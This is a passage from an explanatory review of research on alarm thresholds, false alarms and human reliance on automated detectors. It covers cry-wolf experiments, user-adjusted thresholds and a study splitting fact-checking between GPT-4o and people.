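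Manzey and colleagues found more mixed results. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while deciding whether to send containers of a chemical for rework. A detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% assisted them, and they could not check its output. The researchers varied the base rate so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. All the students learned the detector's accuracy through practice and then saw it in a table.

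By the second half of the experiment, people acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on nearly all when 70% or 90% were true. Individuals used different strategies, although the averages at the lower values resembled probability matching, which means acting on the same percentage of alarms as are true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine in ten, 16 acted on only some, and three acted on nearly all. Those who acted on only some still responded to more alarms than probability matching would predict: 20% when 10% were true, 47% when 30% were true and 66% when 50% were true.

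The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so in groups where fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring every alarm earned the most points. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in these groups did more of it. If a miss had been 50 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring every alarm would have been a serious mistake.

### When people can check the alarm

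The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students open a display that showed this. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do the arithmetic. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more.

As a result, people made the most accurate final decisions after an alarm when the smallest share of alarms was true. They decided correctly after 98% of alarms when 10% of the alarms were true, but after 87% when 90% were true, because they often acted on the more reliable alarms without checking. However, checking took time from other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, people completed about 19% fewer arithmetic orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

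Two more experiments, with 60 students each, made checking less attractive. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect, and people ignored most alarms when 10% were true. Three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. But people still checked most alarms when 30% were true. A heavy workload therefore seems more likely than a somewhat slower check to bring back the cry-wolf effect.

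In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied false alarms outside the laboratory. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close, at five US facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a larger share of false alerts were no more likely to respond late, or not at all, to true alerts, and these facilities did not have more losses of separation between aircraft. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

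This fits the second laboratory experiment, because controllers already watch the aircraft on radar and can judge an alert for themselves. But the study was a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, because it covered only five facilities and more than half of the alerts were true, compared with about one in seven for the sepsis program. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African airspace where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false, and the American result is little evidence of how controllers behave there.

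Counting unanswered alerts can also mislead. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of these alerts were very brief. A controller does nothing wrong by ignoring an alert that disappears within seconds, or one that sounds after they have already turned one of the aircraft. Only responses to true alerts can show whether false alerts have done harm, and the count should include actions the controller took before the alert.

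People sometimes switch an alarm off to avoid its false alarms, which reduces its hit rate to zero whatever the threshold. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) mentions a rig accident in which the crew had turned off the general safety alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. This may have added to the death toll.

### Do false alarms also make people distrust silence?

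Several experiments suggest that the simple hypothesis is only half right, because misses mainly affect reliance but false alarms can reduce both reliance and compliance. If so, a designer can estimate compliance largely from false alarms but needs to consider both kinds of error to estimate reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid to detect these failures, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

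The false alarms hurt performance more than the misses did. On the gauge task, students whose aid gave false alarms had a final d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid missed failures and 3.03 for those with no aid. The false-alarm group also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even while their aid was silent. Since their aid never missed a failure, they had no need to watch the gauge during silence. Dixon and colleagues took the worse tracking as evidence that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

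Another possible explanation is that the students looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge an alarm. That aid sounded an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student could be fairly sure that one was coming within seconds. The students also acted on 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so acting on false alarms hurt their performance more than ignoring true ones did.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler avoided this problem by showing a red or green cue in every trial. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. The researchers measured compliance by how far a red cue lowered a person's threshold from its unaided level, and reliance by how far a green cue raised it. They varied the predictive value of one colour between 75% and 95% while holding the other at 90%.

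Changing the accuracy of the green cues made no clear difference to compliance. But people gave no weight to the green cues when only 75% of red cues were right, even though 90% of the green cues were right. They did use the green cues when 95% of red cues were right. An ideal person would have given the green cues the same weight in both conditions. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of misses on compliance, but the effect of false alarms on reliance was large.

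Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss, so that any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to trust the detector when it is silent. Another proposed explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, but in this experiment both kinds of error were equally visible and people received feedback after every decision.

A later experiment weakly supports the second explanation. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer let 72 students spend two points on another look at an image, with ten points at stake in each decision. Some students believed they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. Students re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both were right 80% of the time. Among students whose detector gave many false alarms,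 those in the cancer version re-checked both kinds of cue often, while those in the tissue version re-checked much less.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, people trusted silence almost completely as long as it was right at least 86% of the time, whether 10% or 50% of the alarms were true. When people could check, misses strongly affected how often they did so. They checked almost no silent cases when silence was right 98% of the time, but about 40% when it was right 93% of the time. Adding the third task reduced that 40% to about 9%.

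The disagreement matters for the choice of threshold. If false alarms also make people inspect cases the detector didn't flag, a lenient threshold takes more time from other work than its alarms alone would. The extra inspections could also catch some of the detector's misses, so whoever sets the threshold has to measure both effects in the actual job.

### Telling people where the threshold is

People may adapt better if they know what kind of errors to expect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. A detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each person used the detector at two thresholds, with a d′ of about 2 at both. The stricter threshold gave a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, and the more lenient one gave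 90% and 24%. The researchers told only half of the participants which threshold was in use.

When the detector became more lenient, the uninformed participants did too. Their average threshold fell from 1.12 to 1.01, so they reported mines more readily. The informed participants' threshold stayed about the same, at 1.12 and 1.09. An ideal person's overall threshold would also hardly have moved, since the base rate and costs were the same. Informed people trusted the detector more, but they did not find mines more accurately. Neither detector setting improved on what people achieved alone after practice. They were right 84% of the time unaided, and 81% or 82% of the time with the detector.

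The lenient setting did not produce a cry-wolf effect, but half of the images contained mines, so 79% of the detector's alarms were true even at that setting. The instructions also wrongly described the 24% false-alarm rate as a share of all images, when it was a share of the images without a mine. As printed, they seem to pair the higher false-alarm rate with fewer detected mines, which is backwards. A clearer explanation might have helped people more.

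### How a worse detector can make a better pair

People's response to false alarms can change which of two thresholds is better. In the 10,000-case example, there are 100 signals, a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, and the detector's own best threshold is 0.23. Suppose a person receives the alarms, has no other evidence and cannot check whether an alarm is correct. They act on an alarm with a probability equal to its predictive value, and they never act without one.

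At a threshold of 0.23, the detector flags 90 signals, but only 18% of its alarms are true. The person therefore acts on 18% of the alarms, and the person and detector together catch 0.18 × 90 = 16 signals. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags 73 signals, but the person acts on 47% of the alarms, and together they catch 34.

| Threshold | Alarms that are true | Cost if detector acts alone | Signals the pair catches | Needless actions by the pair | Cost for the pair |
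|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 18% | 924 | 16 | 74 | 4,276 |
| 0.90 | 47% | 1,452 | 34 | 38 | 3,325 |
| 1.35 | 72% | 2,224 | 40 | 16 | 2,998 |

From each row to the next, the detector gets worse but the pair gets better. Raising the threshold from 0.23 to 0.9 loses about a fifth of the detector's hits but makes the person 2.7 times as likely to act on each one. The pair's cost is lowest at a threshold of about 1.35. In an earlier section, the best threshold for the ideal pair with rare signals was more lenient than the detector's own. The same organisation could therefore have reason to move the threshold in either direction, depending on how its staff behave.

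However, a stricter threshold helps much less than better compliance. A person who acted on every alarm at the first setting would catch 90 signals at a cost of 924. If they acted on only 41% of alarms at a threshold of 0.23, the pair would do as well as it does at 0.9, and at 49% it would match the best that any threshold can achieve with a probability matcher.

The reversal also depends on how compliance changes with the predictive value. The next table gives the best threshold for four kinds of people who have no evidence of their own.

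| How the person responds | Best threshold | Signals caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alarm | 0.23 | 90 | 924 |
| Acts on half of the alarms at any setting | 0.23 | 45 | 2,962 |
| Acts on every alarm if at least 39% are true, otherwise on none | 0.75 | 77 | 1,254 |
| Acts with probability equal to the predictive value | 1.35 | 40 | 2,998 |

Ignored alarms are a reason to move the threshold only if a stricter setting makes people act on a larger share of alarms. Someone who ignores half of all alarms at every setting does a great deal of harm, but moving the threshold would not change that share. Some people in the laboratory switched abruptly from ignoring alarms to obeying them. For such people, the threshold need only be strict enough to make them switch.

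### Choosing between a stricter threshold and other remedies

The choice between raising the threshold and working on the response depends first on why people ignore alarms. If ignoring them is the best choice under the person's own payoffs, as Getty and colleagues found, the organisation should change those payoffs. In the example, an alarm with a predictive value of 18% is worth acting on if a miss is more than 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The organisation considers a miss 50 times as bad. But staff who get complaints about every needless action, and seldom hear about a miss, may behave as if it were less than 4.6 times as bad. An experiment that changed only the payoffs would show whether this is why they ignore alarms.

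If people would gain by acting but don't realise it, feedback or training may help. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested feedback on 80 students who sorted products with the help of a detector that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better detector and raised the combined sensitivity, but it did not reduce their use of the worse one. Base rates were equal in this experiment. With rare signals, people would wait much longer for feedback on a true alarm.

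An organisation can also require people to act on alarms. Manzey and colleagues recommend this where misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check the alarm. Their example is airline pilots, who normally have to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions. Such a rule is sensible if every alarm deserves action, but the person no longer exercises judgement, so the threshold should be set as it would be for a detector that decides alone.

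When staff can check alarms, making the checks easier may be better still. Suppose staff check every alarm in the example and each check reveals the truth. At a threshold of 0.23 there are about 506 alarms to check and 10 missed signals, and those misses are as bad as 508 false alarms. Checking every alarm is better than acting on every alarm if a check is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.9 there are only 154 alarms to check, but the misses are as bad as 1,371 false alarms. This stricter threshold would be better only if a check were more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Real checks are less certain, and the calculation assumes that staff have time for them, which the experiment with the third task gives some reason to doubt.

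Direct evidence also supports leaving a threshold lenient. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) studied cockpit traffic alerts and found that alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. It concluded that systems prone to misses appear to harm performance and that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified.

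None of these experiments tested the reversal. Manzey and colleagues changed the predictive value through the base rate, and Knocton and colleagues moved the threshold but used common signals. A direct test would give comparable groups of staff the same rare signals, with one group at a lenient threshold and the other at a strict one. Some staff in each group would also get feedback, new incentives or a faster way to check alarms. The test would compare the share of true alarms that people act on, how quickly they act, how many signals they catch when the detector is silent, and how much other work they get done. If staff at the lenient setting act on the same share of true alarms as those at the strict one, false alarms are not causing people to ignore alarms, and raising the threshold would only add misses. If they act on a much smaller share, and none of the other remedies raises it, the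 stricter setting is the better choice.

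## Fitting the threshold to the user, and whether users can set it themselves

The calculations so far give one threshold for everyone who uses a detector. But users differ in skill, and each sees both easy and hard cases, so a threshold that suits one person or task may not suit another.

*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) uses collision warnings in cars to show how hard it is to guess which users need which threshold. A lenient setting misses few dangers but gives many false alarms, and a strict setting does the reverse. Novice drivers often overlook danger, so they may be safest with the lenient setting. Experts notice most dangers anyway, and frequent false alarms might only tire them or teach them to ignore the warning. But the opposite argument is just as plausible. An expert easily disregards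 a false alarm, while a novice may brake suddenly, so perhaps the novice should have the strict setting.

Researchers have documented both effects, and only a trial can show which is larger for a particular warning. The answer may also depend on the weather, because in rain experts may need warnings about more dangers and a novice's sudden braking becomes riskier. A company that gave novices the lenient setting in summer might have to swap the settings in winter.

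For ideal users, the theory gives the best threshold. The next table uses the earlier rare-signal example, in which the detector had a d′ of 2, 1% of cases were signals, and a miss was as bad as 10 false alarms. It varies the person's d′ and gives the best detector threshold for each pair of person and detector, along with the total penalty for errors in 10,000 cases.

| Person's d′ | Best detector threshold | Alarms | Cost at the best threshold | Cost at 0.47 |
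|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 312 | 686 | 731 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 771 | 480 | 480 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1,123 | 237 | 239 |

The detector should alarm more often for a more skilled person, because that person rejects more of the false alarms. But giving everyone the middle setting raises the expected loss by only 7% for the least skilled person and 1% for the most skilled. If personal settings make a big difference in practice, it is probably because real people depart from the ideal in different ways.

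Skill can also change how common signals are. According to Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, good operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If a careless driver is in danger 1% of the time and a careful one 0.2% of the time, the predictive value of an alarm is 18% for the careless driver and 4% for the careful one. The careful driver's β* is also five times as high, which is a reason to give that driver a stricter setting. Skill has this effect in driving a car or running a power plant, but not in reading X-rays, because a radiologist's skill doesn't change how many of the patients are ill.

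### An experiment with a spell-checker

Gadala and colleagues tested whether the better setting depends on the user's ability and the task's difficulty. They had 47 people, mostly students, correct the spelling in four passages of about 650 words each. A simulated spell-checker marked suspicious words in red but suggested no corrections. Participants knew it made mistakes. Each person edited one easy and one hard passage at the lenient setting, and one of each at the strict setting. The researchers presented the two settings as different spell-checkers and randomised their order.

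They also kept the total number of detector errors the same at both settings, so only the mix of misses and false alarms differed. The last column shows the number of misspellings that participants failed to fix and correct words that they made wrong.

| Passage | Setting | Misspellings the detector missed | Correct words it marked | Average errors left by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Lenient | 0 | 9 | 6.8 |
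| Easy | Strict | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Hard | Lenient | 0 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Hard | Strict | 7 | 5 | 12.0 |

The setting made little difference on average, but its effect varied with the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. Gadala and colleagues divided the participants into a more able and a less able half by the number of errors they left in all four passages. On the easy passages, the more able editors left 30% fewer errors with the lenient setting, while the less able did better with the strict one. On the hard passages, the less able did better with the lenient setting, and the setting hardly affected the more able. The researchers suggest that some words in the hard passages may have been too difficult even for good spellers, whether or not the detector marked them.

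The statistical support for this pattern is mixed. Eight tests examined whether the better setting depended on ability, and only one was significant (p = 0.040). For that test, the researchers used the easy passages, measured ability by editing errors and scored each word by whether the final text was right. When they measured ability with a separate dictation test instead, the result was p = 0.098. None of the four tests on hard passages was significant, and neither was any of the four that gave credit for noticing a misspelling but correcting it wrongly.

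Four further tests checked whether the effect of ability on the better setting differed between easy and hard passages. Three were significant (p = 0.013 to 0.038), and the fourth was slightly above the cutoff for significance (p = 0.052).

The 30% figure should probably be discounted somewhat, because the editing score used to split participants into two halves counts the same errors as the result. A participant who happened to do badly on one passage was more likely to land in the less able half for that reason alone. Scores on the easy passages varied more under the lenient setting (a standard deviation of 3.1, against 2.6), so chance could have produced part of the pattern. The dictation test, which doesn't have this problem, supports the conclusion that ability and difficulty jointly affect which setting is better, but it provides less evidence about the size of the effect.

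The dictation test also shows how hard it is to choose a measure of ability. People who did well on it corrected more misspellings, but they wrongly changed almost as many correct words as the others did (7.3 on average, against 7.6). An employer who used such a test to assign settings would learn who finds signals well, but not who copes well with false alarms, which is the ability that both arguments about drivers depend on.

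At the end, 35 participants said which of the two spell-checkers they preferred. They were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that had worked better for them (p = 0.23). Better spellers were no better at picking it, and neither were people for whom the setting had made a large difference. However, participants had received no feedback on their results and only stated a preference afterwards, so this is weak evidence about how people would set the threshold themselves if they had some feedback.

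### What happens when people set the threshold

Some experiments have let users set the threshold themselves. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier one by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), in which about 30% of users' adjustments went in the wrong direction. These users still performed nearly as well as people whose warnings adjusted automatically to the best threshold, probably because a small move in the wrong direction does little harm when the threshold is already close to the best one.

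Botzer and colleagues tested what information helps people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students acted as quality inspectors, and their only evidence about each product was a red or green cue from a detector. The students set the detector's threshold and could change it after every ten products. All of them knew the share of faulty products and the penalty for each error. One group received no other information. A second group also saw the hit and false-alarm rates for any threshold they considered, and a third saw the predictive values of the red and green cues.

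The table gives the average thresholds as ln β, so zero means β is 1. The penalty was 120 points for one type of error and 50 for the other.

| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best threshold | Chosen with predictive values | Chosen with hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

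Every change in the table is in the right direction, but most are too small. This is the "sluggish beta" that people also show with their own thresholds. Predictive values helped people respond to the base rate, and the group that saw them lost the fewest points, 8.7 per product, compared with 11.8 for the group with no extra information. The group that saw hit and false-alarm rates lost 9.9, which was not significantly different from either. But the predictive-value group almost ignored the costs. Their threshold moved by only about 0.2 when the other error became the costlier one, although it should have moved by about 1.75.

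The second experiment, with 57 students, showed this weakness more clearly. Participants began in a situation that called for a strict threshold. Then either the base rate or the costs changed, and the best threshold became −0.86 in both cases. People who saw predictive values set the threshold too low when the base rate changed, at −1.6, and much too high when the costs changed, at 0.4. People who saw hit and false-alarm rates chose −0.3 and −0.4, respectively.

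The students' own accounts suggest why. Many said they looked for a setting where one of the percentages on the screen was about 95% and the other about 85%. When the percentages are predictive values, this rules out any setting at which many alarms are false. Botzer and colleagues warn that this habit would lead to extremely strict thresholds when faults are very rare. In the example where a detector with a d′ of 3 decides alone and 1% of cases are signals, a user who wants 80% of alarms to be true needs a threshold of about 1.53. The detector then catches 49 of 100 signals, and the total cost is 2,575 instead of 924. If one case in a thousand is a signal, a detector set to meet the same 80% target catches 18% of signals.

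Hospital staff also made small adjustments to alarm limits in one study. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) analysed a month of heart-rate alarms from five units at one hospital, where monitors sounded below 50 and above 130 beats per minute unless staff changed these limits. Staff changed them for 51% of the 337 patients who had such alarms, and the first change came after a median of 17.9 hours. They typically raised the upper limit by five beats and lowered the lower limit by one, and the alarms became no less frequent. In one case, staff lowered the limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms, and 41 more followed in the next 2.6 hours.

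This study counted alarms and did not examine whether other limits would have been better for the patients. A nurse may have good reason to be cautious about a slow heartbeat. Still, staff changed the limits sooner for patients whose alarms were frequent, which suggests that they were reacting to the alarms rather than choosing limits for each patient on arrival.

### What a user would need to know

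Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users often cannot find the right threshold because it is hard to work out, especially since users react strongly to false alarms, and because the information needed is hard to collect. A user would have to know the base rate, the costs, the detector's hit and false-alarm rates at each setting, and how their own behaviour would change with the setting.

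A small calculation shows how slowly users learn this from experience. Suppose a screener handles 20 cases a day for 250 days a year, and one case in a thousand is a signal. The detector has a d′ of 3, and the screener is choosing between thresholds of 0.23 and 0.9.

| Per year | Threshold 0.23 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 5 | 5 |
| Signals the detector misses | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 209 | 41 |

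The stricter setting prevents 168 false alarms a year but adds 0.86 misses. If the detector's output were the final decision, the stricter setting would be better as long as a miss was less than about 195 times as bad as a false alarm. But the screener will notice the drop in false alarms within weeks and may never notice the extra misses. Even at the stricter setting, the detector has a 20% chance of catching all five signals in a year.

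For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a careful screener would need about 340 noise cases at each setting to compare the two false-alarm rates, or seven weeks of work in total. Comparing the two hit rates would take about 80 signals at each setting, or 32 years, even if somebody told the screener about every miss.

A screener who learns only from experience will therefore tend to choose a threshold that is too strict when misses are very harmful. Better feedback would help when signals are common, but it cannot make up for the shortage of cases when they are rare. An organisation with 100 such screeners would see 500 signals a year, enough to compare the two settings within months if it recorded them.

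### Who should choose the setting?

A threshold fixed by the designer is defensible when users and cases are much alike, or when the best settings differ but a compromise works almost as well, as in the table for ideal users. It also gives an alarm the same meaning for everyone, which matters when staff share equipment or take over each other's cases. The designer should still choose the threshold for the detector and the person together. Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues therefore treat a driver and a collision warning as a team in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*.

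Professionals may accept a threshold that someone else has chosen. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional sleep scorers use an AI detector for brief sleep disruptions. The researchers chose its threshold mainly to avoid misses, reasoning that clinicians could deal with the false alarms. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none, although they were judging the whole system and not just its threshold.

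Gadala and colleagues favour setting the threshold for each group of users or type of task after a trial. A trucking company, for instance, could draw up rules for its drivers. This is defensible if the trial used the actual detector, the best setting clearly differed between groups, and the company can tell in advance which group a driver belongs to. However, signals will usually be far more frequent in a trial short enough to be practical than in the real job, so more of the trial's alarms will be true and people may act on them more readily than they would at work. The company should check the chosen settings against records from normal use.

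Automatic adjustment works best when the right threshold depends on something a machine can measure. Meyer and Sheridan, as cited by Gadala and colleagues, suggested an alarm for newborn intensive care that changes its threshold as the baby gains weight. If the base rate changes by a known amount, the formula for β* gives the new threshold for a detector that decides alone. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a model and setting them automatically whenever possible. But the user needs to know when the threshold has moved, because an alarm from a strict detector is stronger evidence than an alarm from a lenient one.

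Adjusting the threshold automatically to a person's ability is harder. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023) presents a program called Modiste that starts with no information about a user and learns which kind of support to offer them in each case, such as the consensus of experts or a language model's prediction. A similar program could choose between thresholds, but it would need feedback on which decisions were right. When signals are rare, it would learn about one user as slowly as the screener does, unless it could pool results from many similar users.

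Some evidence supports letting users set the threshold. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared two warning systems in a simulated computer security task, one with a fixed lenient threshold and one whose users chose the threshold. People who could choose trusted the system more, acted on more of its alarms and performed better. They tended to prefer strict thresholds, and those more willing to take financial risks chose stricter ones. Since the comparison group had a lenient threshold, part of the benefit may have come from the stricter settings rather than the choice itself, and a third group with a fixed strict threshold would have shown how much.

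Wiczorek and Zirk recommend user-set thresholds only for work where safety matters less. Letting users set the threshold is also easier to defend when they bear the consequences themselves, often see both misses and false alarms, or have information that the detector lacks. Botzer and colleagues give the example of a cook who makes a smoke alarm less sensitive before preparing a stir-fry. Where misses are rare and serious, the organisation should at least limit the range of settings and show users how many misses and false alarms to expect at each setting.

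## Automating some cases, referring the rest, and choosing what to show

An organisation can split cases between a detector and a person by giving the detector two thresholds. The detector dismisses cases below the lower threshold, acts on cases above the upper one, and refers the rest to the person. For example, a bank's program could let most card payments through, block the few that are almost certainly fraudulent, and pass the doubtful ones to staff. Some breast-screening programmes split cases in a similar way, as a later section describes. The designer has to decide where to put the two thresholds and what to tell the person about the referred cases.

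### Where to put the two thresholds

Let x now stand for the detector's calibrated probability that a case is a signal. If correct decisions cost nothing, silence costs x·C_M on average and an alarm costs (1 − x)·C_FA. Suppose that a person who receives the case misses a share m of signals, flags a share f of noise cases, and spends time worth r. Referral then costs x·m·C_M + (1 − x)·f·C_FA + r. Setting this equal to the cost of silence gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of an alarm gives the upper one:

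lower threshold = (f·C_FA + r) / [f·C_FA + (1 − m)·C_M]

upper threshold = [(1 − f)·C_FA − r] / [(1 − f)·C_FA + m·C_M]

If a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1, the person gets 20% of signal cases and 20% of noise cases wrong, and reviewing a case adds no loss, the detector should refer cases with a signal probability between 20% and 80%. If each review adds a loss of 0.05, the range narrows to between 25% and 75%. At a loss of 0.3 per review, the range disappears.

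When misses are much worse than false alarms, both thresholds are low. Suppose that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a review is 0.05 times as bad as a false alarm, and the person errs 10% of the time in each direction. The detector should then refer cases in which the probability of a signal is between 0.3% and 14%. Above 14%, it should act without referring the case, because the person would wrongly dismiss one real signal in ten.

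These formulas treat the person's error rates as fixed, but those rates change with the probability the person is shown. A high probability lowers their threshold and may also make them look less carefully. Using the formulas therefore requires measuring how well people do at each probability shown.

### Comparing people with the detector at each probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) reduces the problem to one curve, V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated probability x of a signal. A detector that decides alone is right with probability x if it calls the case a signal and 1 − x if it calls it noise, so its best accuracy is max(x, 1 − x). The rule is to automate the case if V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and refer it to a person otherwise.

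If one error is worse than the other, an analyst can measure the average cost of people's decisions at each probability x and compare it with the smaller of x·C_M and (1 − x)·C_FA.

If only accuracy matters, this rule would never bypass an ideal person, because they can always copy the detector, which keeps their V(x) at or above max(x, 1 − x). Real people can do worse than that because they give the detector too little weight. The table shows both kinds of people, with a d′ of 1 and errors independent of the detector's. The last column is for someone who moves their threshold only half as far as they should, roughly like the average participant in the dot experiments.

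| Probability shown | Detector alone | Ideal person | Person who shifts half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 87.8% |

The detector should bypass the second person above about 0.77 and below about 0.23. At 0.9 the ideal person adds only 0.1 percentage points, so an organisation would automate those cases too if the person's time cost anything.

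The shape of V also determines what to show the person. Suppose half of the referred cases have a probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9. An ideal person who sees each case's own probability is correct 79.6% of the time. If they see only the average, 0.7, they are correct 74.7% of the time. Showing the exact probability is best whenever V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

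V need not be convex. If people stop looking for evidence when the detector reports high confidence, withholding some of that information may help. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Dell'Acqua found in 2022 that a less precise AI signal raised overall accuracy because people made more effort.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that a message conveys. This excludes any effect of wording, so "likely true" must work exactly as well as a figure with the same meaning. It also excludes most kinds of overlap between the person's evidence and the detector's. In the extreme case, both have identical evidence. If the message is that the detector's probability is 0.5, the person can only guess. If the message is that the probability is either 0 or 1, with equal chances, the average is still 0.5, but the person's own evidence shows which it is, so they are always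 right.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 41,969 statements drawn from Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. The detector was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, used without internet access. They turned its output into a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online made 45,030 judgements. They saw the model's probability next to each statement and could search the web. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20.

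People were right 73.5% of the time, and the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The averages are close only because people did better than the model on some statements and worse on others. When the model gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, so V(0.5) = 0.62. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than the model. The curve V was approximately convex, so the best design was to automate the statements outside these limits and show people the exact probability for the rest.

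Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, then predicted the accuracy of five arrangements. They registered the arrangements and their cutoffs in August 2024. In the second stage, in September, 2,000 new people each judged eight statements under every arrangement.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
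|---|---|---|
| Model decides clear statements, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model decides clear statements, people judge the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three average probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the model's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

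Automating the clear statements and showing people the probability for the rest was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting aided people decide every statement, and 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero.

But nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements well. Showing people the probability for the referred statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In the second row, people knew only that 57% of the referred statements were true. V is nearly flat in the middle of the scale, so they did about as well with this average as with each statement's probability.

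A more elaborate design would not have helped much either. The researchers estimated that a program combining each person's assessment with the model's probability as well as possible would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly more than the simple split.

The predictions were less accurate for unaided people, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements on which the model was confident were probably easier for people too, which violates their assumption. The correlations between the model's assessments and people's were small here, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The method's predictions could be further off in a hospital where the detector and the doctor read the same image.

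### Effort and overconfidence

People did worse than the model when it was confident, but reduced effort seems to explain little of the gap. They did make less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the model was sure it was true than when it gave a probability of 0.5. But the researchers estimate that seeing the model's probability made people's own evidence point to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often when that probability was below 0.25, and only 0.1 points less often overall.

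Overconfidence in their own evidence reduced people's accuracy more than misuse of the model's evidence did. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how people combined their own evidence with the model's. Giving their own evidence its proper weight would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their use of the model's evidence. The ideal combination would have raised it by 2.2 points. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

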